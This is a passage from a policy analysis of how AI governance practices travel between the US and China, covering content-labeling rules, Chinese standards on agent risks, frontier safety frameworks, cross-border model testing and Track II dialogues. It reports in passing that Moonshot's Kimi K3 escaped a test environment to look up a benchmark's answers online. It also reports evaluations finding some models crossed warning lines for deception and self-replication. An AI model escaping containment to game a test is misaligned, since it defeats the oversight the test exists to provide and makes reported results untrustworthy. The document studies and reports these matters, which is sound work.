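There is less evidence that California copied China. The dates allow it, and California's "manifest" and "latent" mean nearly the same as China's "explicit" and "implicit." But a US Senate bill from July 2023, which did not pass, had already proposed requiring a visible notice and metadata giving the tool and the time of creation. California's required fields are closer to that bill's than to China's. European lawmakers were also requiring machine-readable marks on AI output while California debated its bill.

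In March 2025, China published its final rule requiring platforms to look for hidden labels, months before California's amendment imposing the same duty became law. Here too, industry had moved first. TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, began reading C2PA records and labeling videos automatically in May 2024, so lawmakers in both places could have seen the practice in use.

Jiang reports that Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing, said on the CAC's website that the labeling measures in TC260's second framework were in line with American and European approaches. This is not a claim that TC260 borrowed the measures.

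### Emergencies and agents

Some foreign ideas in Chinese AI standards arrived so long ago that they now look domestic. TC260's September 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies cover preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and review. Providers have to form a response team, rehearse, notify regulators, and contain incidents, for example by suspending the service. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, the guidelines closely parallel China's existing standards for cybersecurity incidents.

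Those cybersecurity standards draw partly on international sources. In 2017, China adopted ISO's standard on managing security incidents, and NIST's 2012 guide to the subject has four similar phases. But the four levels of severity, from "general" to "especially major," come from the Chinese government's system for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. A drafter in 2025 could have written the whole text from Chinese documents without knowing that part of the method was originally foreign.

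AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, gave TC260 a more urgent problem in early 2026. OpenClaw, an open-source agent by an Austrian programmer that can operate a user's computer and online accounts, spread quickly in China. AI Safety in China describes a series of warnings from the industry ministry, the national cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security, whose "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" referred to the agent's lobster mascot. TC260 then drafted a practice guide on how to install, configure, use and remove the agent, and how to choose a cloud service to run it on.

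As with ChatGPT in 2022, a foreign product prompted China to act when it did, and China did not need a foreign rule to do so. American officials were working on the same problem, and in January 2026, before most of the Chinese warnings, CAISI asked the public for information on securing AI agents. TC260 has since moved on to related products, and in July it opened a consultation on AI browsers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on AI Browser Security Practice* (2026).

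The American element in this work is technical. China's industry ministry is preparing a standard for the secure use of the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024 as a method of connecting AI models to tools and data. Chinese developers use the protocol, so Chinese standards writers have to address it regardless of their government's view of Anthropic.

Professional vocabulary moves between the two countries in the same way. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework groups agent risks under identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool use, and memory. Its examples include goal hijacking, tool poisoning and polluted memory. OWASP, an international association of software security specialists, had published a list in December 2025 that included "agent goal hijack," "identity and privilege abuse" and "memory and context poisoning." TC260's drafters may well have read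 it, since CAICT had cited an earlier OWASP list, but security engineers in many countries were already using these terms.

### Washington's worry about the committees

US administrations of both parties have worried about Chinese influence in standards bodies. The Biden administration's 2023 standards strategy warned that strategic competitors were using these bodies to advance military and authoritarian aims. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 said Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's framework. Two months later, China's TC260 added AI's use of energy and other resources to its list of risks.

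The worry has some basis, because a country whose companies write a standard can favor its own patents and products, and a surveillance standard can make intrusive technology easier to sell. ISO's rules offer some protection. A draft needs two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it, so no single country can push a text through. But a country can send more experts and propose more drafts than any other.

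The usual reply is that staying away from standards work would strengthen Chinese influence. The United States came close to doing so after the Commerce Department restricted exports to Huawei in May 2019. American companies did not know whether they could still discuss technology in meetings that Huawei attended, and some of their engineers stopped taking part. In June 2020 the department wrote an exemption for standards work, explaining that the confusion had sidelined American companies. Siddiqui and colleagues credit the Biden administration with such exemptions, but the first Trump administration created this one and the Biden administration widened it. They also find that support for taking part in global standards work has been among the most consistent features of American AI policy.

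China is meanwhile building another forum. In July 2026, governments signed the agreement for the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, and China's economic planners issued an action plan that includes writing rules and standards jointly, according to *网信产业动态周报*, a Chinese industry weekly. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework gives the organization a role in coordinating technical standards. If governments come to prefer that forum, American experts could lose some of the influence they have through ISO.

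Because China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, any text that American engineers contributed to it is now part of a Chinese national standard. TC260's new AI safety working group may give them another opportunity for influence in China. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, suggested exploring ways for countries to recognize each other's test results. Countries would first have to agree on testing methods, which American engineers can influence only if they help write them.

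## Have safety frameworks and model testing spread between American and Chinese developers?

Model testing has spread further than safety frameworks. Chinese researchers now test AI models for many of the same dangers as American and British laboratories, often with the same tests. But Chinese companies have been much slower to publish the core of a frontier safety framework, the rules for what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

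### How a framework works

A developer writes a frontier safety framework before it knows what its next model will be able to do. The framework usually has five parts:

1. The developer describes a threat, such as a model that helps people with little training make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of skill at which the threat would become serious.
3. It commits to testing its models for that skill, typically during training, before release and afterward.
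4. It lists the safeguards a model needs once it reaches the threshold, such as better protection against theft or filters that block dangerous requests.
5. It adopts a decision rule. If the safeguards are not good enough, the company holds the model back or stops developing it.

Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is an example. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the company could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold. Under Anthropic's rule, that doubt was enough to require stronger protections without proof that the model was dangerous. The company therefore tightened security around the model's weights, the files that contain the trained model, and made the model harder to trick into giving dangerous answers.

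Safety frameworks and model testing came from American and British laboratories. In May 2023, a group led by researchers at London-based Google DeepMind called for testing models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first safety framework that September, with help from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the three frameworks and found that all set conditions for halting development and release. The frameworks also called for tests that bring out everything a model can do, since a less thorough test could make a dangerous model look safe.

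### From the White House to the AIIA

Companies also made joint promises. In July 2023 seven American developers agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. In May 2024 Britain and South Korea collected commitments from companies around the world at a summit in Seoul. Twenty companies eventually signed, including the Chinese developers Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. That December the AIIA announced commitments from 17 Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek. A revised version followed in July 2025, at a conference session that CnAISDA organized.

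| Subject | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | AIIA, 2024 | AIIA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before release, by the company and outsiders | Before release and, as appropriate, during training | Before release and throughout the model's life | Same |
| Severe risks | Names weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication as subjects for testing | Each company sets thresholds for intolerable risk | Promises safety research, including on agents and robots | Promises to assess abuse in "frontier fields", which it does not define |
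| When to stop | No rule | No development or release if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | No rule | No rule |
| What to publish | Each model's abilities and limits | A safety framework | Information about models | Same |

AI Frontiers finds that the AIIA commitments closely mirror those from Seoul. The two texts are similar on testing, but the AIIA left out the thresholds and the promise to stop, which make the Seoul text a commitment to a framework. In that respect, the AIIA text is closer to the White House list. The AIIA's drafters could have used either text, and they could also have found the duties to protect data and assess a model before release in China's own rules.

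The 2025 revision kept the first five commitments unchanged, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). It expanded the sixth, on research, to cover the prevention of misuse, but removed the mention of agents and robots. A new seventh commits companies to take part in international dialogues and share what they learn about managing risk. This is unusual for a domestic industry pledge and suggests that the drafters were writing partly for a foreign audience.

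It is unclear whether DeepSeek signed the revision. Concordia AI reported that five companies, including the phone maker Honor and the telecommunications company ZTE, had joined the original 17, but AI Frontiers found DeepSeek conspicuously absent from the second round. The AIIA's website may have carried over the original names.

### Who kept the promises?

By late 2025, none of the three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had published a framework. Five of the other 17 signatories had not either, by Zhang and colleagues' count. Yet an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had frameworks, more than double the number a year earlier. Three companies are a small sample, but Chinese developers generally publish little about dangerous capabilities. In a Concordia AI survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, only three of 13 Chinese developers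 had published results from risk evaluations.

Compliance with the AIIA commitments is even harder to check. The alliance's website describes 43 common practices for carrying them out, but Concordia AI found the descriptions generic and of little help in judging individual companies. Some companies may do more than they disclose. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results.

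Zhang and colleagues still reported no framework from the three Chinese signatories in June 2026. On August 14, Zhipu announced its GLM-5.3 model but held back the weights for two weeks to finish safety evaluations and security work, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Vetted security partners took part, and Zhipu published the model's scores on two hacking tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before they can use the models best at attacking software. Zhipu's process resembled a safety framework because it included a threat, a test and a safeguard, but Zhipu stated no threshold beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have stopped the release.

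In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company cannot solve the problem by stopping alone. Anthropic had invented this commitment, the strictest part of the American model, and Chinese companies had not yet copied it. METR's policy director worried that without clear yes-or-no thresholds, danger could build up gradually. California and New York, however, have made publishing a framework a legal requirement.

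### What the documents had in common in 2024

Siddiqui and colleagues collected their 44 documents in April 2024, before the AIIA commitments, so their study provides a baseline. Thirty documents were Chinese and 14 American, and the researchers read them in the original languages. They tagged passages line by line according to the risk discussed and the remedy proposed, using a modified version of AGORA's categories, and this produced 430 quotations. Two researchers separately graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The grades are informed judgments rather than measurements, because the researchers did not calculate how consistently different readers tagged the same passage.

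The overlap was strong on transparency toward users, reliability, using AI to improve safety, and consulting a wide range of groups. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities and most kinds of testing. Both countries wanted standardized tests before and after release, but they were testing for different things.

American developers explicitly called for dangerous-capability evaluations in their reports. Chinese companies knew about these evaluations, and a Tencent white paper cited American ones, but the companies had not adopted them systematically. Baichuan, a Chinese developer, reported tests of its models' general abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) but none for dangerous capabilities. CAICT's benchmark included hazardous chemicals, but as forbidden content in the same category as gambling and pornography, so it tested whether a chatbot would give an illegal answer.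 President Biden's 2023 executive order instead addressed how much AI adds to what a would-be weapon maker could already do with the internet.

Part of the gap may come from the choice of documents. The three American company documents were reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where you would expect to find safety tests. The 13 Chinese company documents included general policy papers. Still, the Tencent paper is good evidence that Chinese companies knew what their American competitors were doing and had mostly chosen not to do it at that point.

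Red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, already had a basis in China. Under a 2023 Chinese standard on machine learning, service providers should test against attackers with different levels of access, from people who can only type questions to people who control the model's internals. The AIIA's promise of red-teaming is therefore poor evidence of foreign influence.

### A Chinese framework with foreign tests

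In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their own safety framework and offered it to developers as a template. It covers seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, AI research that runs without human control, deception by a model, self-replication, and collusion among models.

The framework sets two lines for each risk: a "yellow line" that serves as an early warning and a "red line" that marks a danger nobody should accept. Developers may release a model below the yellow line normally and keep monitoring it. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its development or release. For example, a model crosses one of the red lines for biology if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread.

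The two organizations then tested 18 leading models, Chinese and foreign. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models crossed the yellow line for manipulation because they were good at changing people's minds. A few models that reason at length before answering crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication. The testers could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons. They said a firmer conclusion would need more detailed work on how an attacker might use a model.

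The testers used foreign tools, which is unusually direct evidence of borrowing. A shared list of risks would be weaker evidence because it could have arisen independently. The framework recommends WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which tests practical laboratory knowledge, both written by American researchers. AI Frontiers reports that the Shanghai laboratory ran evaluations with Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the results as a sign of convergence with British and American work.

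The two lines have a more mixed origin. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, proposed them in July 2024 along with a "45-degree law," which holds that safety should improve in step with capability. A few months earlier, an international group of scientists meeting in Beijing had called for red lines, so the term was already in use. The 45-degree law gave the framework a Chinese source, which may have helped it politically. Concordia AI reported that an official from China's economic planning agency praised the law in 2025 as a leading domestic example of thinking about frontier safety.

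The framework's main weakness is that it binds no company. It shows that Chinese experts can write and apply a full framework, including a rule for stopping. MiniMax and 01.AI have no such framework, but a lack of Chinese-language examples does not explain why.

### Tracking risk and certifying products

Concordia AI has also built a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which repeats its tests as new models appear. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest risk score reached by any model rose over one year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. These figures cover only the riskiest model in each area, so they are weak evidence about a typical one. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores despite being among the most capable,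 which suggests that good safeguards lower a model's score.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19, and in August it announced that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. New tests in version 2.0 could account for part of the rise, but a real increase in risk is plausible because the models also became much better at hacking during 2026.

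CAICT's tests have more official weight. In July 2025 it rated 15 models for the safety of their coding abilities, two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable," the lowest category. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, most of the models lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Among other things, CAICT measured how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code. This is much closer than a check for forbidden content to the American concern with what a model adds to a person's abilities. CAICT's report on the tests cites risk assessment frameworks from the European Union, Britain and major AI developers, so its staff had at least read the foreign work.

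Jeffrey Ding later wrote in ChinAI that he had been wrong to conclude from CAICT's 2025 update that its benchmark had shrunk to little more than a test for hallucination, because he had missed the coding evaluations. CAICT is also still interested in content. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found that 6 percent of the reasoning DeepSeek's R1 model produced before answering touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk.

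CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous. In 2026 it invited companies to register for another round in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicize results. The certificates give companies a reason to take part, and anonymity spares them embarrassment, but customers who want to avoid the two high-risk models cannot identify them.

### Frameworks as emergency planning

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Chinese universities, propose making safety frameworks compulsory by fitting them into the emergency system that Chinese officials already use. Under China's Emergency Response Law, officials handle an emergency in four phases: they try to prevent it and prepare for it, watch for early signs, limit the damage, and rebuild. TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies follow the same phases. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside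 earthquakes and infectious diseases.

A framework would be used mainly before an emergency. A company would set thresholds and plan safeguards in the first of four phases and run regular tests in the second. In the third, it would cut off access to a dangerous model and report the incident. In the fourth, it would investigate without assigning blame and revise its framework. Zhang and colleagues compare their aim to making buildings fire-resistant rather than adding fire escapes. They recommend that Chinese regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers maintain a framework.

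This would be a deliberate case of what Acharya calls localization. It has a reasonable chance of appealing to officials because it presents a foreign corporate practice as filling a gap in a Chinese law. The current chatbot standard, with its fixed pass marks, also shows that regulators will set numerical tests for models. Deciding in advance how much ability is too much would be harder. The CAC can judge whether an answer breaks Chinese content rules, but it would need CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory to judge whether a model is close to being useful to a weapon maker.

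By Zhang and colleagues' account, Anthropic published a framework, other companies followed, and company frameworks then informed the rules in the European Union, California and New York. This suggests borrowing, although they describe other jurisdictions as "independently reaching similar conclusions" about how to manage catastrophic risks. If China adopted the proposal, it too would be borrowing an approach that began with one American company.

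### American tests of Chinese models

The leading Chinese developers usually release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI can test them without the developers' cooperation. It began with several DeepSeek models in 2025 and published at least three more evaluations between May and July 2026.

| Model | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the best American models | Outside the published evaluation |
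| Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | Similar overall to an American model six months older, and in hacking to one four months older | Allowed help with attacks on software; blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Well behind the best American models at hacking, but ahead of GLM-5.2 | Did not prevent attempted attacks |

The DeepSeek evaluation is the most informative about method. CAISI (2026) treats models like students and test items like exam questions. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and finds the values that best fit the results under this formula:

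P(model *i* solves task *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI converts ability into a score, and V4 Pro scored 800 while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are well over ten times V4 Pro's.

DeepSeek had reported that V4 Pro was roughly level with American models only two months old. Its results differed from CAISI's mostly because of the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, the scores were 44 and 78. CAISI had committed to its list of tests beforehand, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

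CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. In a shorter summary, CAISI (2026) said the model seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI also noted that anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can get around the safeguards.

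British and American testers examined Kimi K3 together in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test with 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps and finished the attack once in ten tries. The network had no defenders, and the testers called their results preliminary.

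Chinese companies have reason to distrust CAISI as a tester. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes CAISI under its new name, says the center is to assess "adversary" systems for backdoors and foreign influence and help ensure American dominance of international standards. (The center was renamed after President Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according to Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.) American officials also accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation, that is, by training it on the output of an American model. Moonshot denied this, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* considers the charge technically weak because the American model came out too late to have had much effect.

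The dispute over where K3's abilities came from was not relevant to the hacking scores. CAISI's published work on Chinese models is also less one-sided than its mandate might suggest. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on one test to check that it was running the model properly, and found V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

These evaluations may also spread testing methods, because CAISI publishes much of what it does. When Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, it published the model's scores on two hacking tests. One was ExploitBench, which the British and American testers had used on its rival K3 three weeks earlier. Zhipu may have chosen ExploitBench without following their example, since it is a well-known public test, but the choice let outsiders compare the two models directly. Chinese testers can also read a draft guide on which NIST is now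 inviting comments. It covers how to measure "uplift", the amount that AI adds to a person's ability to do something.

### Moonshot removes hacking data

On October 23, 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately weakened the model's hacking ability. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters story, the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and practice tasks while keeping its general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability."

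*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of attacks on real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. The released model is therefore still far better at hacking than K3, which worried British and American testers in July. One reason may be that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, which had already learned from whatever was in its own training data.

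The scores fit the company's stated aim quite well. K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open model without the cuts, but scores lower with them. However, Moonshot compared its model with what others had already made, whereas most frontier safety frameworks set a threshold by the harm a model could do. Under Moonshot's standard, the acceptable level of hacking skill rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

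Moonshot could have borrowed from foreign work. OpenAI had filtered material on biological and chemical weapons out of the training data for an open-weight model released in August 2025. The same month, researchers from the open-source group EleutherAI and UK AISI published a study of the method, also for biology. Moonshot very probably knew of both, since they address the problem it faced, which is that users can strip safeguards from an open model. Users cannot easily restore knowledge the model never had. Zhipu's delayed release of GLM-5.3 gave Moonshot a Chinese example as well. This does not prove that Moonshot took the idea from anyone, since a competent engineer could think of leaving out the hacking data.

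Moonshot had good reason to show foreign governments and customers that it was careful. In July the White House accused the company of distillation and of using banned American chips, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and a place on the US trade blacklist were possible, Lawfare reported. In August its K3 model drew further criticism after it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

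Moonshot also had domestic reasons. A week before the release, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. Moonshot must have prepared its training data before then, so the proposal can't explain the cuts unless officials had warned the company in advance, but it may help explain why Moonshot publicized them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* also says that Beijing may introduce different levels of control for open-weight models, which would reward developers who could show restraint.

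Moonshot probably both borrowed from British and American practice and responded to pressure. Its method closely resembles recent practice in those countries, and the pressure explains why it acted in the autumn of 2026 and not with K3 in July. The case for borrowing would be much stronger if Moonshot published a framework with a threshold it had set before training, or if it filtered its next model even though a rival had already released one that was better at hacking.

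## Do unofficial expert dialogues change what governments do?

Unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts are hard to assess because the participants keep most of what they say private. Some participants think they helped prepare the best-known AI agreement between the two governments, the November 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They may be right, but American officials had also been pressing China on AI directly, and that pressure is enough to explain the statement.

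### How a Track II meeting works

People at a Track II meeting do not represent their governments. Most are former officials, academics or think tank researchers, and some work for companies. Track 1.5 meetings also include serving officials. In August 2026, Chinese government agencies and the Asia Society took part in a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

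In *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024), Concordia AI counted eight Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues on AI since 2022, only two of them mainly about frontier AI safety. Most participants were foreign policy and military experts, and fewer were scientists, company representatives or specialists in biology and computer security. According to Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, Concordia AI's count was 12 by September 2026. Both counts cover dialogues between China and the West, so some may not involve Americans.

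The longest-running of these dialogues is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University. Several participants described its methods at a public event, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start it, said the two teams agreed at the outset to keep the talks private and published nothing for a few years. They also made time for dinners and side conversations, which Meserole thought did a lot to build trust.

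Before the early rounds, the two teams exchanged memos. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If each country believes the other doesn't understand these failures and will rush unsafe systems into its military, each has a reason to rush as well. A memo showing that the other team understands the failures weakens that reason.

The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident, deliberately leaving unclear which country's system it was. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices revealed which dangers worried each side most. According to an article in China-US Focus, such simulations are especially valuable, and the most productive talks on military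 AI will continue to be unofficial ones about practice.

Deniability matters because a government can be held to what its officials say. If an official suggests a limit on military AI, the other government may treat it as an offer. If a professor suggests the same limit and the idea is poorly received, the government can say that the professor did not speak for it. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" about what comes out of it. The drawback is that participants cannot make promises on behalf of their governments.

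Participants can bring ideas to governments by publishing reports, briefing officials or taking government jobs. Edelman said officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or "50-page studies" of every issue, so they rely on outside experts to explore the options.

Track II meetings can also expose information that a government would rather keep secret. Guest and Williams (2024) warn in *Topics for track IIs* that participants might reveal how advanced their country's AI is, or share technical knowledge with military uses. For instance, a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer but also more useful to an army. Guest and Williams recommend subjects that avoid most of this risk, such as how companies assess risks and which "red lines" nobody should cross.

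### Three kinds of dialogue

| | Brookings and Tsinghua | International Dialogues on AI Safety | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI in national security | Extreme risks from advanced AI | The digital economy, including chips, AI and wireless networks |
| Participants | Mostly security and technology experts | Leading AI scientists and some governance experts | Former officials, academics and industry experts |
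| Rounds | 12 since October 2019 | Five since October 2023 | Eight by October 2025 |
| Main product | A glossary and reports | Public statements | A written agreement with recommendations to both governments |

The Brookings dialogue grew out of a conference in Beijing in July 2019. According to Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Brookings approached Fu Ying, the center's chair, who later became the public champion of CnAISDA. Private foundations have paid for the dialogue, so neither government could end it by cutting funding.

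Much of what the participants gained was knowledge about each other. Schneider said the United States had published policies on military AI, while the American team was still waiting for comparable documents from China. The Americans also learned that many of their Chinese colleagues doubted artificial general intelligence would arrive soon. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity expert, said current methods would not produce it, though Xiao described a "very fierce debate" on the question in China.

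The scientists' dialogues aim for publicity. Their organizers' own list, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, shows a statement from each of the first four meetings:

- Near Oxford in October 2023, they called for global action on AI safety.
- In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI development.
- In Venice that September, they called safety a global public good. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks governments to prepare for AI emergencies and support research on verifying safety claims.
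- In Shanghai in July 2025, they addressed AI systems that pursue goals people did not intend.

A fifth meeting took place in London, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a China Focus essay by Yaqi Li, a recent international relations graduate. The statements have authority because scientists including Bengio and Yao support them.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American nonprofit, holds its dialogue with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Discussions are off the record, but the two delegations negotiate a text and publish it with their names. *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), from the October 2025 round in Beijing, recommends that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centers or critical infrastructure. It also calls for official talks on AI safety that focus on compatible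 testing methods, and for a separate dialogue on loss of control among leading laboratories and safety experts.

These recommendations are specific enough that outsiders can check whether governments follow them. The delegates also recommended preserving or increasing the number of Track II dialogues, as would be expected from people who take part in them.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

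On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru. The White House statement, quoted in NDTV's *Biden And Xi Unite On Nuclear Safety*, said they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." This is the best candidate for an example of American and Chinese experts influencing their governments on AI.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue begins |
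| February 2023 | A US declaration on military AI includes a promise of human control over nuclear weapons, which Washington had already made with Britain and France |
| November 2023 | The US explains that it has removed the promise from the declaration; Biden and Xi agree to hold talks on AI |
| May 2024 | American and Chinese officials discuss AI in Geneva |
| August 2024 | Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, discusses AI safety with Xi; Brookings and Tsinghua publish their glossary |
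| November 2024 | Biden and Xi make their statement in Lima |

Colin Kahl, who led the American team in the Brookings dialogue, said at the think tank's 2025 event that the experts had found that they agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, and that they were proud the two presidents had endorsed "this principle." He did not claim that the presidents got it from the experts. He also gave no date for the experts' agreement, so it is impossible to tell whether they reached it before or after the American promise became public.

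Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further and said that progress on human control over nuclear weapons had come from the glossary. This is hard to believe, because the glossary appeared only eleven weeks before the Lima meeting, and the United States had made its promise at least a year and a half before the glossary appeared.

The idea may even have moved from the American government to the dialogue. Kahl had been under secretary of defense for policy, a top Pentagon post, earlier in the Biden administration. His government already supported human control when he argued for it in a Track II meeting.

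There is also testimony that official pressure was what mattered. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh* that the administration had "pushed hard" to get AI safety onto the presidents' agenda. By his account, Beijing was unreceptive at first but gradually decided that the subject carried little risk and that other countries expected the two leading powers to act. Gewirtz was describing AI safety in general, not the nuclear sentence, and he too was talking about his own side's success. But written sources support his account of the official contacts. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* lists AI safety and risk among the subjects discussed in August 2024. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously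 optimistic* also attributes the nuclear agreement to the official talks in Geneva.

The wording doesn't settle the question, because nothing in the Lima sentence points specifically to the Brookings dialogue. The American promise, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023), covered "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence covers only the decision, so it would still allow AI to analyze the radar and satellite data that a president sees before deciding. It could therefore be the American promise cut down to what China would accept. But Xi had used the phrase "human control" about AI in general since October 2023, so the Chinese had their own source for it.

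Perhaps nobody needed persuading, because both militaries already wanted humans to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan said the agreement was not prompted by concern that either country was about to hand control of those weapons to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). A year before Lima, Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to such a deal, which he called "the lowest-hanging fruit."

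A government may agree with a principle but still decline to sign it. The United States removed the nuclear promise from its 2023 declaration because the passage might have kept other governments from endorsing the rest. China had never publicly made such a statement before Lima, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). It had also resisted nuclear arms talks with the United States for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. So even if the Chinese military already held the view, that does not explain why China was willing to say so jointly with the United States.

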